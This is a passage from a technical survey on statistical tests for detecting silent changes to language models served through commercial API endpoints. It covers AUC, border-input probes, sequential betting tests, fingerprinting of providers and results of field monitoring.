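AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of changes a test detects against its false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen comparison of the original model with an altered one scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.915 does not mean the test is right 91.5 percent of the time.

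Two tests with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at the threshold a monitor would use. Suppose the first test gives 80 percent of changes a score that no unchanged model ever reaches, and cannot distinguish the other 20 percent from no change. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and at a 1 percent false-alarm rate it detects about 80 percent of changes. The second test scores every change above 80 percent of the unchanged comparisons, but the other 20 percent of unchanged comparisons get scores just like those of changes. Its AUC is also 0.9, but with the threshold raised enough to limit false alarms to 1 percent, it detects only 5 percent of changes.

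If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to detecting about 57 percent of changes at a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 30 percent at a 1 percent rate. The TinyChange figures are also averages over very different alterations, so a high average can combine near-certain detection of pruning with near-chance detection of LoRA changes. The AUC is useful for choosing a method, but a threshold with a stated bound on false alarms has to come from another source, such as the permutation test.

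### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints do not return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter. In the later paper on token-efficient detection, they recover much of the sensitivity of logprob tests from text alone, provided the monitor can set the temperature close to zero. They look for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

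Lowering the temperature τ widens the gap between two tokens, as in the running example, but it also makes the model settle on its most likely token, and an answer that never varies cannot reveal small changes in the scores. Which effect is larger can be determined mathematically.

Suppose a small change to the weights moves the score of token i at a rate u_i. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on the prompt and the temperature only through a signal-to-noise ratio, whose square is

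SNR² = (variance of u_i over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities) / τ²

If only two tokens matter, with probabilities p and 1 − p, this becomes p(1 − p)(u_1 − u_2)²/τ². The table gives its value for u_1 − u_2 = 1. One column is for the running example's probe, which the model answers "yes" 30 percent of the time at temperature 1, and the other is for a probe whose two answers are equally likely.

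| Temperature | Original "yes" rate of 0.3 | Exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.00002 | 100 |

Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition and prove it for any number of tokens. If one token has the highest score by a margin Δ, the probability of all the others shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ). This falls faster than τ², so SNR² goes to zero with the temperature. If at least two tokens are tied for the highest score, the variance approaches a positive value while τ² keeps shrinking, so SNR² grows without limit. This growth doesn't occur if the change moves all the tied scores by the same amount, but almost no direction of change does that.

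Suppose an update raises the score of one of two tied tokens by 0.05. At temperature 1, this raises the token's probability from 0.5 to 0.5125, and each answer supplies about 0.0003 nats of evidence, measured as in the earlier theory. At temperature 0.1 the same update supplies 0.03 nats per answer, and at 0.01 it supplies 0.65. The running example's change in probability from 0.3 to 0.5, much larger than the one at temperature 1, supplies 0.0872 nats per answer.

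Exact ties are common in practice, although they should never happen between real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to limited-precision rounding and small fluctuations between requests. To find border inputs, they send thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. Three tries have a 75 percent chance of revealing an even two-way tie. They calculate that three tries require the fewest requests per border input found, unless more than three-quarters of the candidates are border inputs. They found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, out of 20,000 prompts each.

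The theory is less well supported at a temperature of exactly zero. Software normally picks the top token without a random draw at that setting, so any variation must come from fluctuations in the computation, and these are not guaranteed to make two nearly tied tokens appear equally often. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes an unexplained difference between the behaviour of commercial endpoints at zero and just above it.

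### The support test and its false alarms

At very low temperature, a border input's answers should be spread evenly over only its k tied tokens. A small change usually breaks the tie and leaves one token. This suggests a simple test that compares the sets of tokens in the old and new samples and reports a change if any token appears in only one set.

With n_1 old answers and n_2 new ones, Chauvin and colleagues bound the false-alarm probability by

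k × (1 − 1/k)^n_1 + k × (1 − 1/k)^n_2

because a false alarm requires at least one sample to miss one of the k tokens. A change that leaves only one of the tokens goes undetected with probability at most k^(−n_1), since the old sample would have to consist entirely of that token. For two tied tokens and equal samples of n answers, they also prove that the two error probabilities of any test must add up to at least 2^−(n+1). The support test's errors add up to at most ten times that.

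Their chosen setting uses 50 old answers and three new ones for each of five prompts. With 50 old answers, misses of this kind are practically impossible. Three new answers are too few to prevent false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws all give the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, and the test then reports that the other token has disappeared. The detection procedure in the paper raises an alarm if any prompt shows a mismatch. With five such prompts and no change, it raises a false alarm with probability

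1 − (3/4)^5 = 0.76

Three-way ties are worse than two-way ties, because three draws miss at least one of the three tokens 78 percent of the time. Uneven two-way ties are also worse than even ones. If the two tokens have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, three draws miss one of them 37 percent of the time on a single prompt, and on at least one of five prompts 90 percent of the time. Taking ten answers per prompt would lower the five-prompt rate to just below 1 percent for even two-way ties, but only to 13 percent for these uneven ones.

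In the experiments, Chauvin and colleagues use a different statistic, the total variation distance between the old and new answers, averaged over the five prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies. They introduce it because an AUC requires a score with an adjustable threshold, but it also prevents most of the false alarms.

Suppose a test uses five prompts, each of which the unchanged model answers in one of two ways with equal probability. Three identical new answers to a prompt give a distance of 1/2 and a two-to-one split gives 1/6, so the average distance depends only on how many prompts get three identical answers. On an unchanged model, at least one prompt does in 76 percent of comparisons, at least four do in 1.6 percent, and all five do in about one in 1,000. If a change makes the model always give the same answer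 to each prompt, all five get identical answers and a high threshold still detects the change. If only three prompts are affected this way, a threshold of four prompts detects the change 44 percent of the time. The published error bounds do not cover the averaged distance, so a monitor would have to set its threshold by this kind of calculation or by simulation.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the averaged version on an extended TinyChange with nine models and even smaller alterations. This version reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.2 a year, the cost of sending all 15 requests every hour. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same cost, although they had tuned its settings and run it at temperature zero to make the comparison fair. Its best result was 0.88, at $67 a year. The border inputs still gave an AUC of 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning, but logprob tracking remained somewhat better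 overall.

Five prompts with ten answers each did better than one prompt with 50, presumably because a given change may leave any one tie intact.

### What a monitor needs for each method

Only the rank test requires the model's weights. The others can use the endpoint's earlier answers as the reference. Miao and colleagues use a trusted endpoint because they are checking a model's identity, but their chi-squared test would work equally well on a relay's past answers. The table lists what each test needs to detect a change and how many new answers the trials used per comparison.

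| Method | What the endpoint must provide | Reference | New answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Weights or earlier answers | 250 |
| Linguistic features | Text | Earlier answers | 8,800 to 22,000 |
| Multiple-choice probes | Text | Trusted endpoint or earlier answers | 250 |
| Rank test | Text | Weights, run locally | 100 |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | Earlier answers | 10 |
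| Border inputs | One token, temperature near zero | Earlier answers | 15 |

Each method's false-alarm level applies to a single comparison between two samples of sizes fixed in advance, so false alarms accumulate if the monitor repeats the test every hour. If every comparison uses the same stored answers, false alarms also tend to cluster, because an unrepresentative baseline affects all the comparisons.

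The trials were also easier than monitoring a live service in one respect. Except in the mixing experiments, every new answer came from the altered model, because the experimenter knew when the change had happened. When a monitor samples a live service at fixed times, the change will sometimes happen partway through a sample. If half of the new answers in the running example came from before the change, the "yes" rate in that sample would average 0.4, and each answer would supply only about a quarter as much evidence.

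## Laboratory trials of sequential tests on language models

Few researchers have tested language models using the results so far to determine when to stop, instead of fixing the number of answers in advance. Their substitutes for the reference distribution P differ widely. Some had many labelled answers from the original model or could keep querying it, one group used only 30 early observations, and another used only a required score.

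### Random numbers as a fingerprint

Zhang and colleagues built IRIS (Information-Rate Inspection from Strings) to identify which model an endpoint serves. They prompt the model for random output, such as a coin flip, a number from 1 to 100, eight digits or a string of 16 bits. Language models are bad at randomizing, and each has its own biases. When asked for random digits at minimal reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b began 41 percent of its replies with 274.

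The auditor first collects labelled replies from a trusted endpoint and from models that might replace the advertised one. Software converts each reply into a list of up to 179 numbers, such as the frequency of each symbol and the number of unbroken runs. The auditor trains a random forest on these lists, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The score of a new reply y is

s(y) = −ln( classifier's probability that y came from the trusted endpoint )

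A high score means the reply is unusual for the trusted model. At a 5 percent level, the test averages the scores of m replies and raises an alarm if the average is higher than 95 percent of the averages from held-out trusted replies.

The auditor has to choose m before querying the suspect endpoint. A cheap pilot takes batches of one to four labelled replies and measures how often a batch from the trusted model scores higher than one from a substitute. This error equals 1 minus the AUC. In theory it falls exponentially with m, so the pilot fits a straight line to its logarithm:

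ln(1 − AUC) ≈ a − I × m

If the error were 0.2 with one reply and 0.1 with two, each further reply would halve it again, and six replies would bring it below 0.01. IRIS uses cautious estimates of a and I, sets m for the substitute on the list that is hardest to detect, and then keeps the plan fixed, so a client knows what an audit will cost before it starts.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The pilot's forecast was within a factor of two of the actual error in 68 percent of 224 checks. Giving more queries to the pairs of models that were harder to separate in the pilot also helped. With an average of about nine queries, 87 percent of pairs reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 73 percent when every pair got the same number. Across 17 models on OpenRouter, eight replies to the eight-digit probe were enough for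 an AUC of 0.99.

The probes can also detect reduced precision. With the threshold set so that about 5 percent of the trusted model's replies exceed it, the 16-bit-string probe flagged 35 percent of single replies from a 4-bit copy of the smallest Qwen3 model. It flagged 74 percent from a 4-bit copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 percent from a 4-bit copy of the 4-billion-parameter model. In a control on the smallest model, 3 percent of replies from a second full-precision run exceeded the threshold.

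False alarms were harder to control. At a nominal level of 5 percent, IRIS raised false alarms in 5 to 8 percent of tests with four replies, depending on the probe, and in 12 to 18 percent of tests with 32 replies. The frozen baseline is again the likely cause, because IRIS sets its threshold from a finite trusted sample.

Some versions of the test need a very large trusted sample. One version, designed for endpoints that send only some requests to a substitute model, raises an alarm after a single sufficiently unusual reply. To keep the total false-alarm risk at 5 percent over m queries, the trusted model must produce such replies at a rate of at most 0.05/m. An auditor who has seen no such reply in 1,000 from the trusted model can be confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent, which allows 16 queries. If larger samples also contain none, 3,000 replies allow 50 queries and 10,000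 allow 166.

### The same probe in a sequential test

In a supplementary trial, Zhang and colleagues dropped the fixed budget and compared a betting test with Wald's test. The null hypothesis was that every reply came from Qwen3 8B at temperature 1, which the trusted sample represented. They used the 16-bit-string probe, replaced 30 percent of the replies with another model's, and simulated 2,000 streams of up to 200 queries. Both tests had a false-alarm level of 5 percent.

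The betting test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model family, and after about 68 when it was a distinct model. It detected each kind of substitute more than 99 percent of the time. When the substitute supplied every reply, the averages fell to about 8 and 17 queries. On an unchanged endpoint, the betting test raised a false alarm in 0.45 percent of streams and Wald's test in 2.35 percent. Rates below the 5 percent limit are expected, because the limit applies to an unlimited number of queries and the trial ended at 200.

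In the hardest case, the only change was a slightly different temperature. The betting test raised an alarm in 0.95 percent of these streams, barely more often than on an unchanged endpoint. That counts as a success for this audit because IRIS isn't meant to flag temperature changes.

Zhang and colleagues still prefer a fixed budget, because the number of queries a sequential test will use can't be known in advance. They suggest combining the two by ending the sequential test when it reaches the pilot's budget, if it hasn't detected a change by then.

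### A live baseline and a tolerance for small shifts

An alarm from IRIS shows that a model produces random strings differently, but not whether the difference matters to anyone. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests one behaviour at a time and scores each answer from 0 to 1 for that behaviour, for instance with an automatic toxicity rating.

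Their reference is the old model itself, which must still be running. At each step, the auditor sends the same prompt to the old and new models and scores the answers, which gives b and b′. A neural network φ, trained only on earlier pairs, turns each score into a value between −1/2 and 1/2. The gambler's money then becomes

W_t = W_(t−1) × [ 1 + φ(b_t) − φ(b′_t) ] / exp(ε)

With ε = 0, this is Shekhar and Ramdas's bet on two streams, with a network choosing the function. When ε is positive, the null hypothesis allows the two distributions of scores to differ by up to ε. The distance between them is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type can achieve. Under the null hypothesis, the term in square brackets averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε). The bet therefore has no positive expected gain, so Ville's inequality applies.

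Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. They ran the test 48 times per version at the 5 percent level, with up to 2,000 prompts. For Llama 3, even the versions closest to the original set off an alarm in almost 80 percent of runs, and the test needed fewer prompts to detect more toxic versions. When they compared each original model with itself, less than 5 percent of runs ended in a false alarm, which is at most one of the 24 runs per model.

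A tolerance keeps the test from raising an alarm over differences that don't matter. For example, changing Llama 3's sampling settings shifted its toxicity scores by an estimated distance of 0.0038. Richter and colleagues used that figure as the smallest tolerance when they checked whether fine-tuning on unrelated tasks had made the model more toxic. With 4,000 prompts per run and low tolerances, the test detected all five fine-tuned versions every time. Detection became rarer as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance from the original. The most toxic version had been trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was more toxic than the version deliberately trained to refuse less.

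For translation, they set the tolerance at 0.0072, the estimated shift from adding worked examples to the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. The average score for overlap with reference translations was 0.297 for Aya and 0.168 for Llama 3. The test detected the difference within 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs.

Dividing by exp(ε) makes the real tolerance wider than the stated one. In the running example, where the rate moves from 0.3 to 0.5, the best bet without a tolerance gains 0.0411 nats per pair. A tolerance of 0.05 subtracts 0.05 nats from every pair, so the gambler loses money on average even though the shift, a distance of almost 0.2, is nearly four times the tolerance. The proof that the test has power one assumes a positive average gain, which no bet can achieve here. The auditor could instead subtract the tolerance from the difference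 before applying the stake, making the factor 1 + λ(difference − ε). The best stake would then gain 0.0235 nats per pair, and an alarm at the 1 percent level would take about 196 pairs, compared with 112 without a tolerance.

### Deciding that an update made no real difference

A tolerance also lets the monitor give an all-clear, because it no longer has to rule out the smallest changes. If the rate of "yes" is still 0.3, a monitor at the 1 percent level needs at least 213 answers on average to show that the rate has moved by less than 0.1 in either direction.

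*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method that gives this kind of verdict. It is for a developer who has both versions of a model and wants to know whether accuracy improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance δ. The reference is the old version's stored answers to a fixed pool of questions. Each question's outcome Y is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is right and 0 otherwise. The average outcome θ is the change in accuracy.

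Human labels are expensive, so another language model first predicts every outcome. SOLD then picks one question X at a time for a person to label, and computes

Z = μ + ( Y − m(X) ) / r(X)

Here m(X) is the judge's prediction for that question, μ is its average prediction over the pool, and r(X) is how often the method picks the question compared with picking at random. The average value of Z is θ however poor the judge is. To test whether θ is at most δ, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − δ) after each label, which subtracts the tolerance inside the bet. Three similar tests cover the other hypotheses:

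- The update is an improvement if the data reject θ ≤ δ.
- It made the model worse if they reject θ ≥ −δ.
- It made no real difference if they reject both θ ≥ δ and θ ≤ −δ.

Each test rejects its hypothesis only if its betting wealth reaches 2/α. For any θ, at most two of the hypotheses are true, and a wrong verdict requires rejecting one of them, so the probability of a wrong verdict is at most α no matter when labelling stops.

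The main difficulty is choosing which questions to label. When the judge is 99 percent sure that only the new version is right, Neyman allocation, the standard method for reducing variance, rarely picks the question because its label will probably match the prediction. If the method picks it at a tenth of the random rate and the true outcome is −1, almost 2 below the prediction, Z would be about −20. The gambler can therefore never stake more than about a twentieth of its wealth without risking debt. To avoid this, SOLD picks each question with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction.

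Zhou, Xie and Liu replayed SOLD on two collections of model changes. The first covered question-answering systems, including the changes from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT and from ChatGPT to GPT-4. The second covered four updates of Llama and Mistral models, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Tolerances ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points. Picking questions at random and ignoring the judge required 2.4 times as many labels as SOLD on the first collection and 5.4 times as many on the second. Neyman allocation required 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD on the second collection.

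None of the 28,800 runs across all methods ended in a wrong verdict at the 5 percent level. In a harder check, a simulation with θ exactly equal to the tolerance, SOLD gave one wrong verdict in 5,000 runs, or eight when it also corrected the judge's probabilities as labels arrived. These low error counts are weaker support for the stopping rule than they appear, because in most of these runs every question on which the versions might differ was labelled, so the change in accuracy was known exactly.

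Accuracy measures only part of a model's behavior. Two versions could word every answer differently, or refuse different requests, and still get the same questions right. SOLD would correctly classify that update as negligible, whereas a test for any change should raise an alarm.

### Thirty observations in place of the reference

The behaviour-shift audit and SOLD both require the old model or its answers to the same questions. A hospital that buys an AI service usually has neither, only what it recorded in the first weeks. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) try to detect a change using only 30 observations recorded before it.

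Their null hypothesis is that every observation comes from one unknown distribution. At each step, the software guesses when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to separate the earlier observations from the later ones. The classifier's output f_t is the bet on the next observation X_t, and the running score is

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × [ 1 + 0.5 × ( f_t(X_t) − average of f_t over the stored observations ) ]

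The added 1 represents a new gambler joining at every step, as in an e-detector. Raising an alarm when M reaches A would guarantee an average run length of at least A if the average over the stored observations were exact. The stored sample is finite, however, and Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues prove the guarantee only in the limit as the sample grows. In their simulations, 30 stored observations were enough for every target run length up to 10,000, but 10 were too few for the highest target.

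However, the average run length can meet its target even when some baselines cause early false alarms. Suppose a monitor always bets on "yes" when it applies this rule to the running example, with a target of 10,000 answers. About one baseline in six has six or fewer "yes" answers out of 30. With such a baseline, an unchanged model adds at least 0.027 nats per answer to the score, and a false alarm comes within about 350 answers on average. Baselines with too many "yes" answers give extremely long runs, which can keep the overall average above 10,000. This may be why the simulated average was far above the target when f stayed fixed. The average was much closer to the target when the classifier kept learning.

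The experiments also compare monitors that look for any change with monitors that look for a particular one. One monitor used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the whole content of a text or image. Another used GPT-4.1 mini to propose yes-or-no questions about what seemed to be changing. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52 to 88 percent. The question-based monitor was the fastest of those that weren't given the true direction of the change, and only slightly slower than one that was. A fixed monitor that looked for ambience by comparing each review with a written description did poorly, so choosing the right change in advance isn't enough if the measurement is bad.

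The most relevant data came from a rheumatology department that uses an AI scribe to draft clinical notes. The vendor updated the model on 25 February 2026 without giving details. The researchers built streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after the update, and recorded how clinicians edited each draft. This time the embedding monitor was faster than the question-based monitor, because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. The question-based monitor described the change more usefully. In one stream, the share of edits that removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91 to 68 percent.

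All the monitors that kept learning detected the update faster than the fixed ones. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues checked false alarms only on the reviews and bird photographs, not on the clinical notes. The notes could also change because the clinicians' habits shift, even if the model stays the same. The question-based monitor relies on a commercial language model, which its provider could also change silently.

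### A required score in place of a reference

The test in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) needs no sample from the old model. Its null hypothesis is that the audited model reaches a required score q on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5 percent of the total. The auditor may search for weak groups in any way, choose each case after seeing the earlier results, and stop at any time.

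The bet is a likelihood ratio like Wald's, with q in place of the reference rate and a lower rate as the alternative. The more flexible versions estimate the lower rate from earlier results and start a new bet at every case, since an auditor may need time to find a weakness. If every group meets the required score, no bet gains on average.

One trial used a pipeline in which a language model extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. People had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, and the model agreed with them 88 percent of the time overall but only 58 percent in the worst category. The required score was 83 percent. An auditor who sampled only the worst category and knew its agreement rate would gain 0.172 nats of evidence per case, enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level after about 17 cases. The automatic auditor had to find the weak categories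 from the text, and it learned to sample them more often.

A second experiment simulated a model that was worse at advanced chemistry questions and ran each method 100 times. An auditor who knew about the weakness could expose it in 15 to 25 cases. When the model had no weak group, no method reported one.

A separate test decides whether the model has passed. Its null hypothesis is that the auditor's search will have settled on failing groups by the end of a set budget of cases. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the budget runs out. The reliability of a pass depends on how well the auditor searches, and auditors who sampled according to a fixed plan often passed models that had a real weakness.

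Testing a model against a required score needs no reference sample because it does not test for change. This makes it more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a model is good enough than to a researcher who wants to know whether it has changed. With a threshold of 83 percent, a model that slipped from 95 to 85 percent would still pass, and one that had always scored 80 percent would fail.

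Every trial that tested for change used a reference sample. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues ran conformal monitors for comparison, which can in principle start without one, but they used half of the 30 stored observations to define the score and the other half to start the ranking. None of these trials used the universal-inference tests or Saha and Ramdas's detector, neither of which needs a reference.

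## What monitoring of live endpoints has found

Field studies of commercial endpoints mostly count alarms that nobody can check, because the people monitoring an endpoint, unlike experimenters in a laboratory trial, usually never find out when the model changed.

In the best-known early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found, as Leshin and colleagues recount, that an update could make a model much worse at particular tasks. The versions were openly different, as Chauvin and colleagues note in their logprob paper, so the changes were not silent. The comparison also took thousands of queries. DailyBench later ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Cheaper probes have since made longer monitoring practical.

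### Following endpoints over time

The largest study is the field trial of logprob tracking. During 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers, for more than four months in all. They could include only endpoints that return logprobs. On OpenRouter, 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request returned them. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

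| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of tracking | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
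| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable, accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, but also for most of the monitoring. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models, closed models had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years and open-weight models had 34 in 31.5, a rate about four times as high. The zeros in the table are weak evidence of stability. DeepSeek's single endpoint was monitored for only about five weeks, and even OpenAI's record is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint-year.

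The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The logprobs recorded from one Crusoe endpoint show that a different token became the most likely answer. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

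A second study, by Chauvin and colleagues, used border inputs, which are prompts with nearly tied answers, instead of logprobs. They searched 93 inexpensive endpoints for such prompts and monitored 53 endpoints that had at least one. They stored 50 answers per prompt, then collected three new answers to each prompt every day for 23 days. Eight endpoints appeared to change. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Two of the others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, so they may have made a similar swap.

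Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, almost three times the rate in the logprob study. The two rates are hard to compare because the studies covered different endpoints and used different rules for raising an alarm. With only eight events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to nearly five per endpoint-year.

The same researchers later surveyed 131 endpoints and found border inputs on 78 percent of them. They can therefore monitor many more endpoints with border inputs than with logprobs, although they had to pay for extra reasoning tokens on some endpoints to reach 78 percent.

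Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor, which collects 800 short replies to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. It converts the first token of each reply into a vector and compares the new replies X with the baseline replies Y using the energy distance,

2 × (average distance between an X and a Y) − (average distance between two X's) − (average distance between two Y's)

which it adds up over the prompts. In a trial on a self-hosted endpoint, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and 8-bit quantization in the first round after each change. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds to detect. There were no false alarms.

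In November 2025 the system monitored live endpoints for Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several providers. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was perfectly stable, while almost every round at DeepInfra set off an alarm. In December the system flagged a change at Parasail, whose staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved to a different hardware provider. The detection was correct, although the model itself may not have changed.

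### Comparing providers of the same model

Two further studies compared providers with a reference or with each other at one point in time, so they cannot show that an endpoint changed. They do show how differently providers serve nominally the same model.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies against Meta's published weights for four Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. On one task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

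This study has the clearest control of false alarms of any described here. The level was 1 percent for each test. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, in at least half of ten repeated samples. If an identical endpoint had a 1 percent chance of rejection in each of ten independent samples, it would fail about once in 40 million audits. Passing means much less. The audit compared text by characters, and in the laboratory that version of the test rarely detected an 8-bit copy. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

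Zhang and colleagues used IRIS, their random-string test, to compare providers with one another. They collected 1,906 replies from OpenRouter providers of three open-weight models and found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. The exception was a pair of 16-bit versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The test easily distinguished DeepInfra's 4-bit version of DeepSeek V3 from an 8-bit version, with an AUC of 0.97.

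Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as different if its p-value was below 5 percent, and reported the better of two probes for each pair. Chance alone could therefore produce one or two differences among 15 identical pairs, but is very unlikely to produce 14. The causes of the differences are less certain. Two providers that both advertised 8-bit versions of Mistral Nemo were perfectly distinguishable, which they attribute to differences in low-level software, but a different prompt template or default sampling setting could also produce such a large gap.

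### What the alarm rules guarantee

Chauvin and colleagues do not state a false-alarm rate for the field monitoring in either of their long-running studies. In the logprob study, they replaced the permutation test from their laboratory work with a stricter rule of thumb. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They flagged a change if the average shift in logprobs was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average over 100 values.

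The threshold of twelve standard deviations does not by itself determine the false alarm rate. If the hourly values followed a normal curve with a known mean and spread, one that high would occur by chance less than once in 10^32 checks. Without assuming a normal curve, the best general bound is Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability to 1/(1 + 12²), or 1 in 145. That would allow up to 60 false alarms a year on every endpoint, though the true rate must be far closer to the first figure. The estimate of the spread is also unreliable. Successive hourly values share nearly all their data, so 100 of them contain only about as much information as three separate comparisons, and an unusually quiet week could make the spread look too small.

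The other condition, a shift above 1.0, probably prevents most false alarms. It requires token probabilities to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average, which makes the field trial much less sensitive than the laboratory method. In the running example, a move from 0.3 to 0.5 shifts the logprob of "yes" by 0.51 and that of "no" by 0.34, an average of 0.42. The rule would not flag this change however long it lasted. The 37 alarms therefore likely undercount the changes, even if a few of them are false.

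For border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues required the average distance from the stored answers to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. On an endpoint with five evenly tied prompts, the distance can reach about 0.5 by chance only if every prompt gives three identical answers, which happens on about one day in 1,000. If the days were independent, the probability of four such days in a row would be about one in a trillion. One endpoint had only one border input, so a given run of four days could cross the threshold by chance with a probability of up to about 1 in 256.

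This rule also misses many real changes. If an update breaks all five ties and leaves one answer to each prompt, the average distance becomes almost exactly 0.5, and random variation in the 50 stored answers can put it just above or just below the threshold. The rule is much better at detecting a complete replacement of the model, which can introduce answers that never occurred before and push the distance towards 1. The rule also cannot flag a change in the first or last four days, so it covered only about 15 of the 23 days.

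Stability Monitor comes closest to the sequential theory. In each round it computes a permutation p-value for the difference between the new replies and the baseline. It combines the p-values using e-values, the single-round counterparts of e-processes, and raises an alarm when the evidence passes a preset threshold. Leshin and colleagues do not give the threshold or a false-alarm rate.

A more basic difficulty is that all the p-values share one baseline. Multiplying e-values gives a valid running score only if each one averages at most 1 given the earlier results. A shared baseline breaks this condition because an unrepresentative one makes all later p-values too small. Suppose a monitor converts each p-value into the e-value 1/(2√p), a standard choice, and multiplies them. By a rough calculation for baselines and later samples of equal size, about one baseline in six would make the product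 grow on an unchanged endpoint until it raised a false alarm. Leshin and colleagues may combine their e-values in a safer way. A monitor could avoid the problem by comparing each round with fresh baseline replies, but this would use them up.

### What unconfirmed alarms can still establish

Without the providers' confirmation, nobody can tell which of the 37 alarms were false. But the endpoints went through about 375,000 hourly checks in total, or roughly 10,000 per alarm, so even if every alarm was false, the average time between false alarms on one endpoint was more than a year. This estimate covers only these endpoints in these months, whereas a theorem about average run length would also cover endpoints not yet observed.

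Coinciding changes provide another kind of evidence. Two of the 37 changes in the logprob study appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Independent random errors would rarely coincide like that, so a common cause is likely, and the number of separate events may be 35. The two DeepSeek changes in the border-input study support each other in a similar way. These coincidences don't identify the common cause, because new weights, new software or a shared surge in traffic could each affect two endpoints together.

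Running the same alarm rule for months on a self-hosted model that nobody alters would be a useful control. Leshin and colleagues ran their trials on a local endpoint of this kind, but a local server lacks a major source of variation in commercial services, where thousands of users share the same machines.

### Why an unchanged endpoint still varies

The theorems assume that an unchanged model gives independent draws from one distribution, but on a live service the distribution can change while the weights stay the same.

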